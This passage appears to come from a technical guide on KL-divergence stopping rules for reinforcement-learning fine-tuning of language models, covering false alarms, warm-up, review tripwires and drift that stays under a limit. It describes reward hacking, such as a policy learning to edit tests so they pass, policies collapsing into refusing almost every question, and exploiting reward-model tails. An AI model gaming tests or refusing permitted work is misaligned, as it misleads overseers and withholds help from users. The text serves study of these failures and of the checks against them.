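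A limit based on earlier runs detects unusual runs, which are not always harmful. With a better reward model, the policy might drift to 20 nats and still improve, while a worse one might cause harm at 5. The limit is therefore better used to prompt a review than to stop training automatically. The range of KL values in earlier runs can also reflect the team's habits more than what is safe. If the team always trained for 2,000 steps, a healthy run of 3,000 steps would probably exceed the old maximum simply because it was longer.

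Comparing runs at the same step avoids part of this problem. Çağatan and Akgün found that in well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the KL grew at first and then increased slowly. If earlier healthy runs typically took 1,500 steps to reach 8 nats, a run that reaches 8 nats in 300 steps is worth inspecting even though it is still below the limit. The earlier runs must have used the same penalty and learning rate, because both affect how fast the KL grows.

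Runs that went wrong are at least as informative as healthy ones. If every such run ended above 25 nats and every healthy one below 12, a tripwire at 12 and a hard stop somewhat below 25 would separate the two groups. If the groups overlap, as they did in the Pythia runs, no single KL value can separate them, and the team needs a judge or another warning sign before it can rely on a stopping rule.

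## Minimum steps before the rule may fire

A minimum-step period keeps the stopping rule from acting at the start of a run, so that unusual early readings don't end a healthy run. How much it helps depends on the rule. With a fixed limit in nats, the main reason to wait is that KL sometimes rises past the limit and then comes back down. A rule based on percentage growth needs a waiting period in almost every run. A persistence requirement, which lets the rule act only after several consecutive readings above the limit, handles random measurement error better than a waiting period does.

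### False alarms from repeated readings

Suppose sampling error alone gives each reading a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. If the program takes a reading at every step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A 50-step waiting period lowers the chance of a false stop only to 92%, because 250 readings remain. Measuring less often helps more, since taking only 20 readings lowers the chance to 18%.

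Sampling error is least likely to trigger a fixed KL limit at the start of training. With a standard error of 0.31 nats, a reading has a 1% chance of exceeding a 9-nat limit when the true KL is about 8.3 nats. A policy that has moved only 1 nat is more than 20 standard errors below the limit. The risk of a false stop is highest when a KL penalty holds a run just under the limit for hundreds of readings, and a waiting period does almost nothing to reduce that risk.

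A persistence requirement reduces false alarms. If the rule needs three consecutive crossings, the chance that any particular three readings all trigger it falsely is one in a million, and the chance of a false alarm in 300 steps falls to about 0.03%. The requirement also loosens the limit slightly. When the true KL is one standard error above the limit, a single reading exceeds it 84% of the time, but three in a row do so 59% of the time.

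The 0.03% figure depends on independent errors, which KL readings often don't have:

- A smoothed log reuses data. If each logged value averages the last ten steps, neighbouring values share nine of them, so one extreme batch can raise ten values in a row.
- Prompts may arrive in clusters. Several batches of coding questions in a row can push up the KL measured on training batches.
- Fixed test prompts carry the same error each time. If the policy happens to drift more on those 256 prompts than on prompts in general, every reading is too high.
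- A wrong sampling temperature or an unmasked prompt also affects every reading.

Even moderate correlation between readings removes most of the benefit of requiring several high readings in a row. Suppose readings still exceed the limit 1% of the time, but half of the high readings are followed by another high one. The chance of a false alarm in 300 steps is then about 78% if the rule fires on a single high reading and 31% if it requires three in a row.

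Waiting for later readings also lets the policy drift further. If the program measures KL every 100 steps and the first reading above the limit comes at step 2,000, the third reading comes at step 2,200. If KL grows as the square of the number of steps, it is 21% higher by then. It is better to stop updating the policy after the first crossing and measure the same weights twice more, using new responses to different prompts. This takes 512 extra responses. It removes errors from shared samples and prompts, but not those from a faulty measurement program.

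### Warm-up and growth from near zero

Many runs begin with learning-rate warm-up, in which the size of the updates rises gradually to its full value. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 10-step warm-up in the reinforcement learning runs for *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. One reason for warm-up is the behaviour of Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. At the first update there is only one gradient to average, so the ratio is 1 or −1. Without warm-up, every weight would then move by about the full learning rate, even if its gradient were mostly noise.

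Learning-rate warm-up keeps early KL low. If the rate rises to its full value in ten equal increments and the policy moves in a straight line, the policy covers 55% of the distance it would cover at the full rate in those ten steps, and its KL is about 30% as large. This can't trigger a fixed limit by mistake, but it makes early readings a poor basis for predicting when the run will reach the limit.

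Percentage growth is a much bigger problem. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers searched for good training settings by running many short trials on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They ended a trial if

$$\frac{\Delta \mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}} > 15\%$$

for five consecutive training steps, where $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is the increase in KL to the reference. In their view, such rapid growth usually means that the policy is changing too quickly between updates and may become unstable. They also ended trials in which the training reward fell by more than 10% per step, or stayed at zero, for five consecutive steps.

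The paper describes no minimum-step period, and the rule needs one. If KL grows exactly with the square of the number of steps, the growth from step $n$ to step $n+1$ is

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{n^2} - 1 = \frac{2}{n} + \frac{1}{n^2}.$$

KL divergence grows by 300% at step 2, 125% at step 3, 78% at step 4, 56% at step 5 and 44% at step 6. The rule would therefore end the run at step 6, although growth would fall below 15% on its own after step 14. With a 10-step warm-up, growth would stay above 15% until step 19.

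The speed of the drift cancels out of this formula. A policy that moves ten times as fast as another has a hundred times the KL at every step but the same percentage growth, so in these early steps the rule can't distinguish a runaway run from a slow one. Much later, the rule becomes very insensitive. At step 1,000, the policy would have to move as far in one step as it ordinarily does in about 72 to raise the KL by 15%.

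Sampling error is also large relative to a small KL. In the example with normal distributions, 256 responses give a standard error of about 40% of the reading when the true KL is 0.05 nats, and about 9% when it is 1 nat. This noise may have kept the rule from stopping some of Chen and colleagues' trials early, since a single reading that grows by less than 15% resets the count. Their search found good settings, so the rule can't have ended every trial at step 6.

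The full method reached 88.17% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 86.35% without early stopping. The researchers removed the KL rule and the reward rules together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the KL rule helped. The benefit also came from a search with a 48-hour budget, where wrongly ending one of many trials matters much less than wrongly ending the only full-size run.

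A team using a growth rule can divide each step's increase in KL by the larger of the current KL and 1 nat. The rule then fires only if KL rises by at least 0.15 nats per step for five steps. A slow run with KL near zero will not trigger it, though a fast run still can.

### Runs that overshoot and come back

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest reason for a waiting period with a fixed limit. The researchers used PPO to train policies with ordinary RLHF and with a method that spreads each response's score over its tokens, giving more to tokens that received more of the reward model's attention. They plotted average reward against KL from the reference during training.

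With ordinary RLHF, the path was hook-shaped because KL rose too far, then fell as training converged. The researchers warned that an early-stopping rule might "trigger too early in such a case", but they inferred this from the plot and did not test a stopping rule. With the spread-out reward, reward and KL rose more steadily, and reward was higher at almost every KL value.

The hook probably depends on the KL penalty. Chan and colleagues used a penalty with a KL target in all their runs, and an adaptive penalty can produce this shape because it can let KL overshoot the target early in a run. Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty in nearly all their runs and found that KL rose throughout training. In a run like theirs, KL won't fall back below the limit after passing it, so waiting only lets the policy drift further.

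Requiring KL to stay above the threshold for three consecutive steps doesn't keep the rule from firing on a temporary overshoot, because an overshoot can last for dozens of steps and the KL readings during it are accurate. Waiting for KL to fall back is reasonable only if it did so in earlier runs with the same settings and the later checkpoints from those runs were good.

### Waiting periods in on-policy distillation

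Two 2026 papers on on-policy distillation use stopping rules with a waiting period. In this kind of training, a student model writes responses and learns to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of a stronger teacher model. Both rules fire when KL to the teacher is low, whereas a limit on KL to the reference fires when KL is high.

Acikgoz and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run once KL to the teacher has fallen to a chosen fraction of its first value, but not before step 20. They applied it to the records of nine completed runs, which they had evaluated every 20 steps. With the fraction set at 0.6, the rule stopped runs at step 49 on average, with 32.1% accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Stopping every run at step 40 gave 33.1%, and training to step 200 gave 30.4%.

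The step-20 minimum had little effect on these results. Step 20 was the first evaluation after training began, and even the easiest threshold to meet, a fraction of 0.8, did not stop any run before step 40. Dividing by the first value works only because KL to the teacher starts high, at about 0.37 to 0.38 nats per token in these runs, whereas KL to the reference usually starts at zero.

The other rule ends individual responses while the training run continues. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, noticed that after a student makes an early mistake or begins repeating itself, the teacher may predict much the same continuation as the student. KL is then low even though the response is bad, and the student learns little from the remaining tokens. Their program averages KL over windows of 64 tokens. For the first 50 training steps, it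 lets every response continue and records the lowest window average in each. It then sets a threshold from those records, keeps updating it, and ends a response after four consecutive windows average below the threshold.

Across two student models, this reduced the average response length from 1,480 to 596 tokens and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%. The method was also more accurate on average than cutting responses at random points, so the gain didn't come only from shorter responses. However, its persistence requirement is weaker than it sounds, because each 64-token window starts one token after the previous one, so four in a row cover only 67 tokens.

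Calibrating a limit on KL to the reference during warm-up is risky. If the policy drifts unusually fast in the first 50 steps, the program would use that speed as its baseline and set the limit too high for a run that needs close control. The calibration should come from earlier runs.

Neither distillation paper compares its rule with and without a minimum number of steps. The argument for setting a minimum when the rule uses KL to the reference therefore rests mainly on arithmetic and on how KL changes during a team's own runs.

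### How far a policy can drift while the rule waits

The rule does not protect the run during the waiting period. Gao and colleagues observed that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it can rise substantially before the rule takes effect. The table compares a run expected to reach a KL of 1 nat at step 20 with one whose distance from the reference grows three times as fast, perhaps because its learning rate is too high.

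| Step | KL in the expected run (nats) | KL with distance growing three times as fast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 6.25 | 56 |
| 100 | 25 | 225 |

A waiting period does the most harm in the runs that drift fastest. The expected run reaches 10 nats near step 63, and the fast run reaches it near step 21. If the rule may not fire before step 50, the fast run will already have reached 56 nats by then.

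If a policy only writes text, a training failure before the rule may fire mostly wastes compute. Fifty steps with 512 responses each use 25,600 responses, about 1% of a 2-million-response run, and the team can go back to the starting weights. A policy that can send messages or change files during training may do things that restoring the old weights doesn't undo, so a long period without the rule is harder to justify.

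### Choosing the period from a pilot

A pilot run with the stopping rule switched off can also show whether the real run needs a waiting period. The program should record KL at every step near the start, and the team should repeat this early stretch with several random seeds. The team then looks for runs where KL rose above the limit and fell back below it, and whose later checkpoints were good. The waiting period should end shortly after the last of these runs fell back below the limit. If there are no such runs, a fixed limit needs no waiting period.

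Suppose the tripwire is 9 nats and the hard stop is 18 nats, as in the earlier example. Three healthy pilot runs with a KL penalty peak at 11, 12 and 13 nats and fall back below 9 by steps 90, 100 and 110. A waiting period of 120 steps would keep the tripwire from firing on similar runs. Extending it to 500 steps would leave the run without a tripwire for another 380 steps, with no evidence of a benefit from the pilots.

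The hard stop should be active from the first step. Its threshold has to be higher than any healthy overshoot, as 18 nats is here. The fast run in the table would reach 18 nats around step 28. Without a hard stop, its KL would reach 324 nats by the end of the waiting period at step 120 if it kept growing the same way.

This protection works only if the program measures KL often enough. If it took one reading every 100 steps, it would not detect the fast run until KL had reached 225 nats. During the waiting period, the program can check KL on every training batch and, if KL crosses the hard stop, confirm the crossing with fresh responses before ending the run.

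```text
if kl is not a finite number:
    end_run(return_to = last_good)

if kl > hard_stop and a fresh measurement confirms it:
    end_run(return_to = last_good)

if step >= min_steps and kl > tripwire:
    if two fresh measurements of the same weights confirm it:
        pause_and_wait_for(reviewer)

if kl <= tripwire or the reviewer has approved this checkpoint:
    last_good = checkpoint
```

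The run may continue above the tripwire during the waiting period. Without the last condition, the program could then save an uninspected policy that had overshot the tripwire as the checkpoint to return to.

The minimum number of steps doesn't carry over to different training settings. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far the policy moves per step, so an overshoot that ended at step 110 might end near step 55. Changing the penalty coefficient or its KL target can change both the size and the timing of the overshoot. Repeating the opening of the pilot takes only a hundred or so steps per seed, far fewer than a full calibration of the limit needs.

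## Harmful changes that stay under the limit

A run can finish far below its KL limit and still produce a harmful policy. A harmful change can add little to the KL because it is rare, or because the reference model already behaved that way sometimes.

### Small, well-targeted changes

Gao and colleagues gave no example of the small, well-targeted changes that they warned could alter behaviour at low KL, but the cost of one is easy to calculate. Suppose the reference model does something in a fraction $q$ of its responses and training raises that fraction to $p$. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every response that contains the behaviour by $p/q$, and of every other response by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The KL is then

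$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

In a bug-fixing task, if the reference model edits the tests to make them pass in 2% of its attempts and the policy does so in 60%, the change adds 1.7 nats to the KL divergence. That would leave more than 7 nats unused under the 9-nat limit from the earlier example. Averaged over a 5,000-token response, the increase is about 0.0003 nats per token.

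When $p$ is 1, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, so a limit of 9 nats allows the policy to always do something that the reference model does once in about 8,100 responses. Tightening the limit is a poor remedy because useful changes add KL at the same rate. A more informative approach is to sample several thousand responses from the reference model before the run and look for the worst ones. Any behaviour found this way could become routine without triggering the stopping rule.

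### Rare prompts

A limit on the mean KL allows more drastic changes on rarer prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000, the policy always gives the same response, and the reference model assigns that response a probability of $e^{-50}$. The KL on that prompt is 50 nats, but this adds only 0.05 nats to the mean over all prompts. Nobody would notice such a small rise, because the standard error of a 256-response measurement was about 0.31 nats in the earlier example.

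Quantiles and category means of the KL divergence can reveal a harmful change only if the measurement includes prompts that the change affects. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is affected, a random set of 256 has a 23% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts.

The training batches are a better place to look. Reinforcement learning can teach a response to a rare kind of prompt only if such prompts appear in training, unless the behaviour spreads from other prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is of this kind, 100 batches of 512 prompts include about 51 of them. Training already computes their log ratios, so recording the highest few in each batch takes almost no extra computation. A log ratio of 50 would stand out in a run where most are below 20.

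### Silence and refusal

A policy can behave badly on every prompt and still have a small KL from the reference model. If the reference model declines to answer 5% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL of only $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. A policy that declines half the time has a KL of 0.8 nats.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward that can push a policy in this direction. To discourage made-up answers, developers sometimes give 1 point for a correct answer, subtract $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. The best policy under this rule answers only when its chance of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 82% when $\lambda$ is 4.5. The paper shows that training can instead produce a policy that abstains on almost everything.

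They prove that total abstention has a finite KL cost. If the reference model answers a given question with probability $p_0$, the cost on that question is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-p_0},$$

and the total is the average over questions. In a case based on their simulations, the reference model answers 88% of questions and gets 55% of its answers right, with $\lambda$ at 4.5. Its average score is about −1.3. Abstaining every time scores 0 and costs 2.1 nats, so it beats the reference model's behaviour whenever the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.6. The paper puts typical coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05.

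The KL penalty also stops pulling the policy back. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of answering and $v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the quantity that training adjusts, with $v_0$ its starting value. Then

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dv} = p(1-p)(v - v_0).$$

The gradient of the reward contains the same factor, $p(1-p)$. When the policy answers only one question in 10,000, that factor is about 0.0001, so neither the reward nor the penalty changes the policy much any more. The run looks healthy in the training logs because the mean reward rises towards zero as the policy makes fewer mistakes, and the KL levels off.

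Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short trivia questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model answers well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model, tested in a single run, also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

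The researchers built the question mix so that answering everything would lose points, and had the model's first token decide whether it answered or refused. They did not test refusals in free text. A low KL limit might also have caught part of this collapse. A median of 1.000 means the starting model refused at least half of those 500 questions less than once in 2,000 tries, so refusing every time gave a KL of at least 7.6 nats on each of them. A shift to refusing adds little KL only when the reference model already refuses fairly often.

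Refusal can also hide drift in the policy's answers, because the KL weights that drift by how often the policy answers. If the answers have drifted by 30 nats but the policy answers only 1% of the time, they add 0.3 nats to the KL.

The obvious safeguard is to count refusals, but a more general one is to measure the KL with the two models swapped, averaging over the reference model's responses. In the 88% example, the swapped KL is 7.7 nats if the policy answers once in 10,000 questions and 17.9 nats if it answers once in a billion, while the ordinary KL stays near 2.1 nats. Because the reference model is frozen, a team can generate its responses once and reuse them throughout the run. The swapped KL can only supplement the ordinary one, since it barely rises when the policy learns new phrases.

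### Reference models that imitate people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to the reference model does not guarantee that it will be close to the people whose writing the reference model learned from. Suppose people never take some action, but an imitator trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1% because the data can't rule it out. The imitator is still a good one, since the KL from people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero to the imitator but an infinite KL to people, because it sometimes does what people never do.

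Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, another program makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever actions maximise the reward. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so if the second is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a KL of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats from then on, however long it keeps acting.

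More training data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the new data, but other simple events still won't have happened, and the complexity of the simplest of these grows extraordinarily slowly as data is added.

The theorem gives no usable number for a KL limit because nobody knows how many extra bits a real case would need. Twenty would require at most 14 nats, and a hundred at most 69. Real language models are also far from this ideal imitator, as the researchers acknowledge. A more practical problem for a stopping rule is that such a policy can behave exactly like the reference model until the event. Its KL on ordinary prompts would be zero, so no limit on that KL would stop training.

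Cohen and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether a policy could exploit an imitator. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training, as the reference model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a small classifier rated from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

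The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Weak penalties stopped mattering once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and stronger ones prevented it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network with a fixed KL budget for each conversation, and raised the budget gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its policy had learned much less than the others.

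With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty responses, because the reference model also predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silences. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not produce silence every time, but it still used nearly all of the allowed KL moving towards it.

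GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the policy with less drift:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won. The researchers point out that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and that probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations include a teacher who stays silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." The policy had probably moved more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitated them.

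The experiment gives another reason to limit the KL of the whole response rather than the KL per token. The researchers continued training with 512-token conversations and the same total budgets, which halved the KL allowed per token. If per-token KL determined behaviour, the teacher should have become more normal. Instead, empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Most of the KL comes from the switch to silence, so the policy can stay silent through a longer conversation with little additional KL.

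A pilot run would probably have exposed this failure, because an independent judge rated the policies poorly at both budgets. The experiment is therefore better evidence against borrowing a limit of 10 or 20 nats than against calibrating one with a pilot. The theorem's scenario is harder to deal with, because a pilot can't include events that have never happened.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model. The new model would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it, and the remaining probability would go to asking a person for help. A policy within a given KL divergence of this cautious imitator would, with high probability, be within the same KL divergence of actual human behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build such a model efficiently enough for practical use.

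They do not recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. Even if the reference model imitated people perfectly, a limit on total variation distance would let the policy give some probability to a harmful action that the reference model would never take. A finite KL limit prevents this, because the policy must give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference model.

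### Rare responses with extreme scores

A small KL divergence can produce a large gain in mean proxy reward if the reward model scores a rare kind of response very highly. Suppose such a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and a proxy score of 1,000, while other responses average zero. Raising its probability to 1% increases the KL divergence by about 0.08 nats and the mean proxy reward by 10.

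In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can happen at any KL limit if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of scoring above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They show that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and a KL divergence from the original that is arbitrarily close to zero.

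The proof starts from scores $X$ that average zero under the reference model. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired gain. These responses each score more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the mean. The cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X > t)}.$$

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero as $t$ rises, while the gain stays at $c$. The table shows this for scores with $P(X>t) = 1/t^2$ and a gain of 10.

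| Threshold score | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | $10^{-14}$ | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

With a light tail, such as $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would cost 9.9 nats.

If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average quality as that model. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while quality doesn't improve, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online post on the same result, adds that such a policy matches the reference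 model most of the time, so samples from it may look normal.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. A run of 2 million responses would sample a one-in-a-million response about twice, and would almost certainly never sample a response with a probability of $10^{-10}$. A reader of the post made the related objection that responses with enough reward to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The reply accepted the criticism, but raised the possibility of future training methods in which people can't observe such outliers. For current methods, it makes sense to log the highest reward in each batch. The KL would be a poor warning, because a response that has become 10,000 times more probable has a log ratio of only 9.2 nats, which is within the normal range for a policy whose ratios average 8 nats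 with a standard deviation of 5.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They found the same pattern when Starling 7B, a larger reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

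They then searched for the token sequences that Starling scored highest. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average and was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats to the KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, though, and rewards from open-ended tasks may behave differently. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so an agent rewarded for profit could have this problem.

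A bounded reward removes the danger. If scores run from 0 to 1, a response that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the mean. Scores from an AI judge that grades from 1 to 10 are already bounded, as are those from a program that marks answers right or wrong. Bounding can cause a new problem where extreme outcomes matter. For example, if a trading agent's reward stops falling past a certain loss, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses.

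A KL limit may not be enough even if the reward model's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without bound. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the responses that a reward model overrates most may also be bad ones.

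They also expect quality to suffer when training continues at a fixed KL, as happens under an adaptive penalty. A policy that can't drift further can still raise its proxy reward by trading quality for more extreme errors. A stopping rule avoids this problem because it ends the run at the limit.

### Chi-squared divergence

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

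$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

A response that has become 10,000 times more probable contributes 9.2 to the KL average but 10,000 to the chi-squared average. Chi-squared therefore penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than KL does. The next table compares the two measures on changes from this section and on the earlier 200-token response, whose tokens each had a KL of 0.085 nats. The last column gives chi-squared on a logarithmic scale.

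| Change | KL (nats) | $\chi^2$ | $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 5% to 100% | 3.0 | 19 | 3.0 |
| A response rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 4.6 |
| A response with reference probability $e^{-50}$ on one prompt in 1,000 | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 43 |
| Small changes to all 200 tokens | 17 | $10^{13}$ | 30 |

The measure also gives a guarantee that survives some heavy tails. Tang and colleagues state it for any quantity $f$, such as the reward model's error:

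$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\big| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f^2]}.$$

The one-in-a-million response with an undeserved score of 1,000 gives a mean squared error of 1 under the reference model. With chi-squared at 100, the bound on the mean error under the policy is about 10, almost exactly the policy's gain. The corresponding bound for KL requires the average of $e^f$ to be finite, and heavy tails make that average infinite.

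Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to bound the improvement in true reward. They start from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. If both rewards are in standard deviations, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error, and chi-squared limits how much the policy can exploit that error. This gives

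$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. A better proxy allows a looser limit on divergence, because the term subtracted in the bound shrinks as $r$ approaches 1.

They apply chi-squared to the states that a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, since a small change in actions can lead an agent to very different states. In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, penalising this combined divergence prevented reward hacking better than penalising changes in actions alone. Chi-squared was also usually less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. To estimate the divergence, they had to train another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour,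 and that network can be inaccurate.

Similarly, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Their chi-squared version changes one line of the method. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained policy is compared with, not every policy that training might produce.

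These results concern penalties used in training. Chi-squared is much less suitable as a stopping limit because ordinary drift makes it very large. In the table, small changes to 200 tokens produce a chi-squared of $10^{13}$, so a limit loose enough to permit them would also permit universal refusal and the exploited high-scoring response. At that value, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement only with a proxy gain of more than two million standard deviations.

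Chi-squared is also nearly impossible to estimate for whole responses. In the earlier example with normal distributions, at a KL of 10 nats, it would take almost 500 million responses to reduce the standard error to the size of chi-squared itself. A few responses with enormous probability ratios determine the average, and a sample of ordinary size will miss them.

Chi-squared can also fail when the tails are heavy enough to make the mean squared error infinite. With $P(X>t) = t^{-1.5}$, a policy can add 10 to the mean reward at a chi-squared of 0.1 by making scores above a million slightly more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and the logarithmic version of chi-squared in the table. Higher-order members penalise large ratios more. In the paper's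 experiments, higher orders kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did, but the researchers had to create the heavy tails artificially or attack the reward model with chosen tokens.

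## Telling harmful drift from useful change after a crossing

A KL reading above the limit means the policy's responses now differ from the reference model's. The reviewer of a paused run must check separately whether they are better or worse, because harmless changes can add more KL than harmful ones. This requires finding out what changed and whether the reward is still accurate for the new responses.

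### Drift that the reward ignores

Training makes the tokens of a high-scoring response more probable, including tokens that did not affect the score. If British spellings happen to appear in slightly more of the high-scoring responses, the policy will use them more often. Accidental changes like this partly cancel out over a run, but what remains adds to the KL.

Suppose the reference model uses British spelling in 1% of its responses and the policy uses it in all of them. That change adds at least $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence. The habit of editing tests, which rose from 2% to 60% of attempts, added only 1.7 nats. Three independent changes like the spelling one would add at least 13.8 nats and trigger the 9-nat tripwire from the earlier example without affecting quality.

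A reviewer can see where the KL comes from by totaling it by token type and by position in the response. The exact KL at each position, summed over the vocabulary, suits this better than $k_1$, which is very noisy for individual tokens. If formatting tokens account for most of the KL, the change is probably cosmetic. If most of it comes from the first sentence, the policy may have changed one early decision, such as whether to answer at all. The breakdown only suggests where to look, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer while adding little KL.

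### Where the reward model is reliable

The policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model form a KL ball. A KL limit would perfectly separate useful change from harmful drift if the reward model were accurate everywhere inside the ball and nowhere outside it. But the reward model's accuracy depends on the responses it was trained on, and some of those may be far from what the reference model usually writes.

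*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares how accurately proxy reward models judge responses that their training data supports and responses that it doesn't. The researchers gave each proxy a second output that predicts the next token in the proxy's own training responses, and counted a response as supported if this output treated every token as possible. They then paired responses from reinforcement learning with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored the same response higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the supported pairs and 58.1% of the unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as reinforcement learning continued.

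Their training method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the value of supported ones unchanged. A KL penalty applies to any token that has become more probable than under the reference model, even if the reward model can judge it well. This difference explains why, in the earlier result, gold reward kept rising at KL values where the penalised runs had begun to overoptimise. A KL limit calibrated on the penalised runs would have stopped the better runs while they were still improving. However, the gold reward was simulated, and the researchers note that human preferences vary more than a model's. They also assume a well-trained reward model, and some prompts may be so unfamiliar that they have no supported responses.

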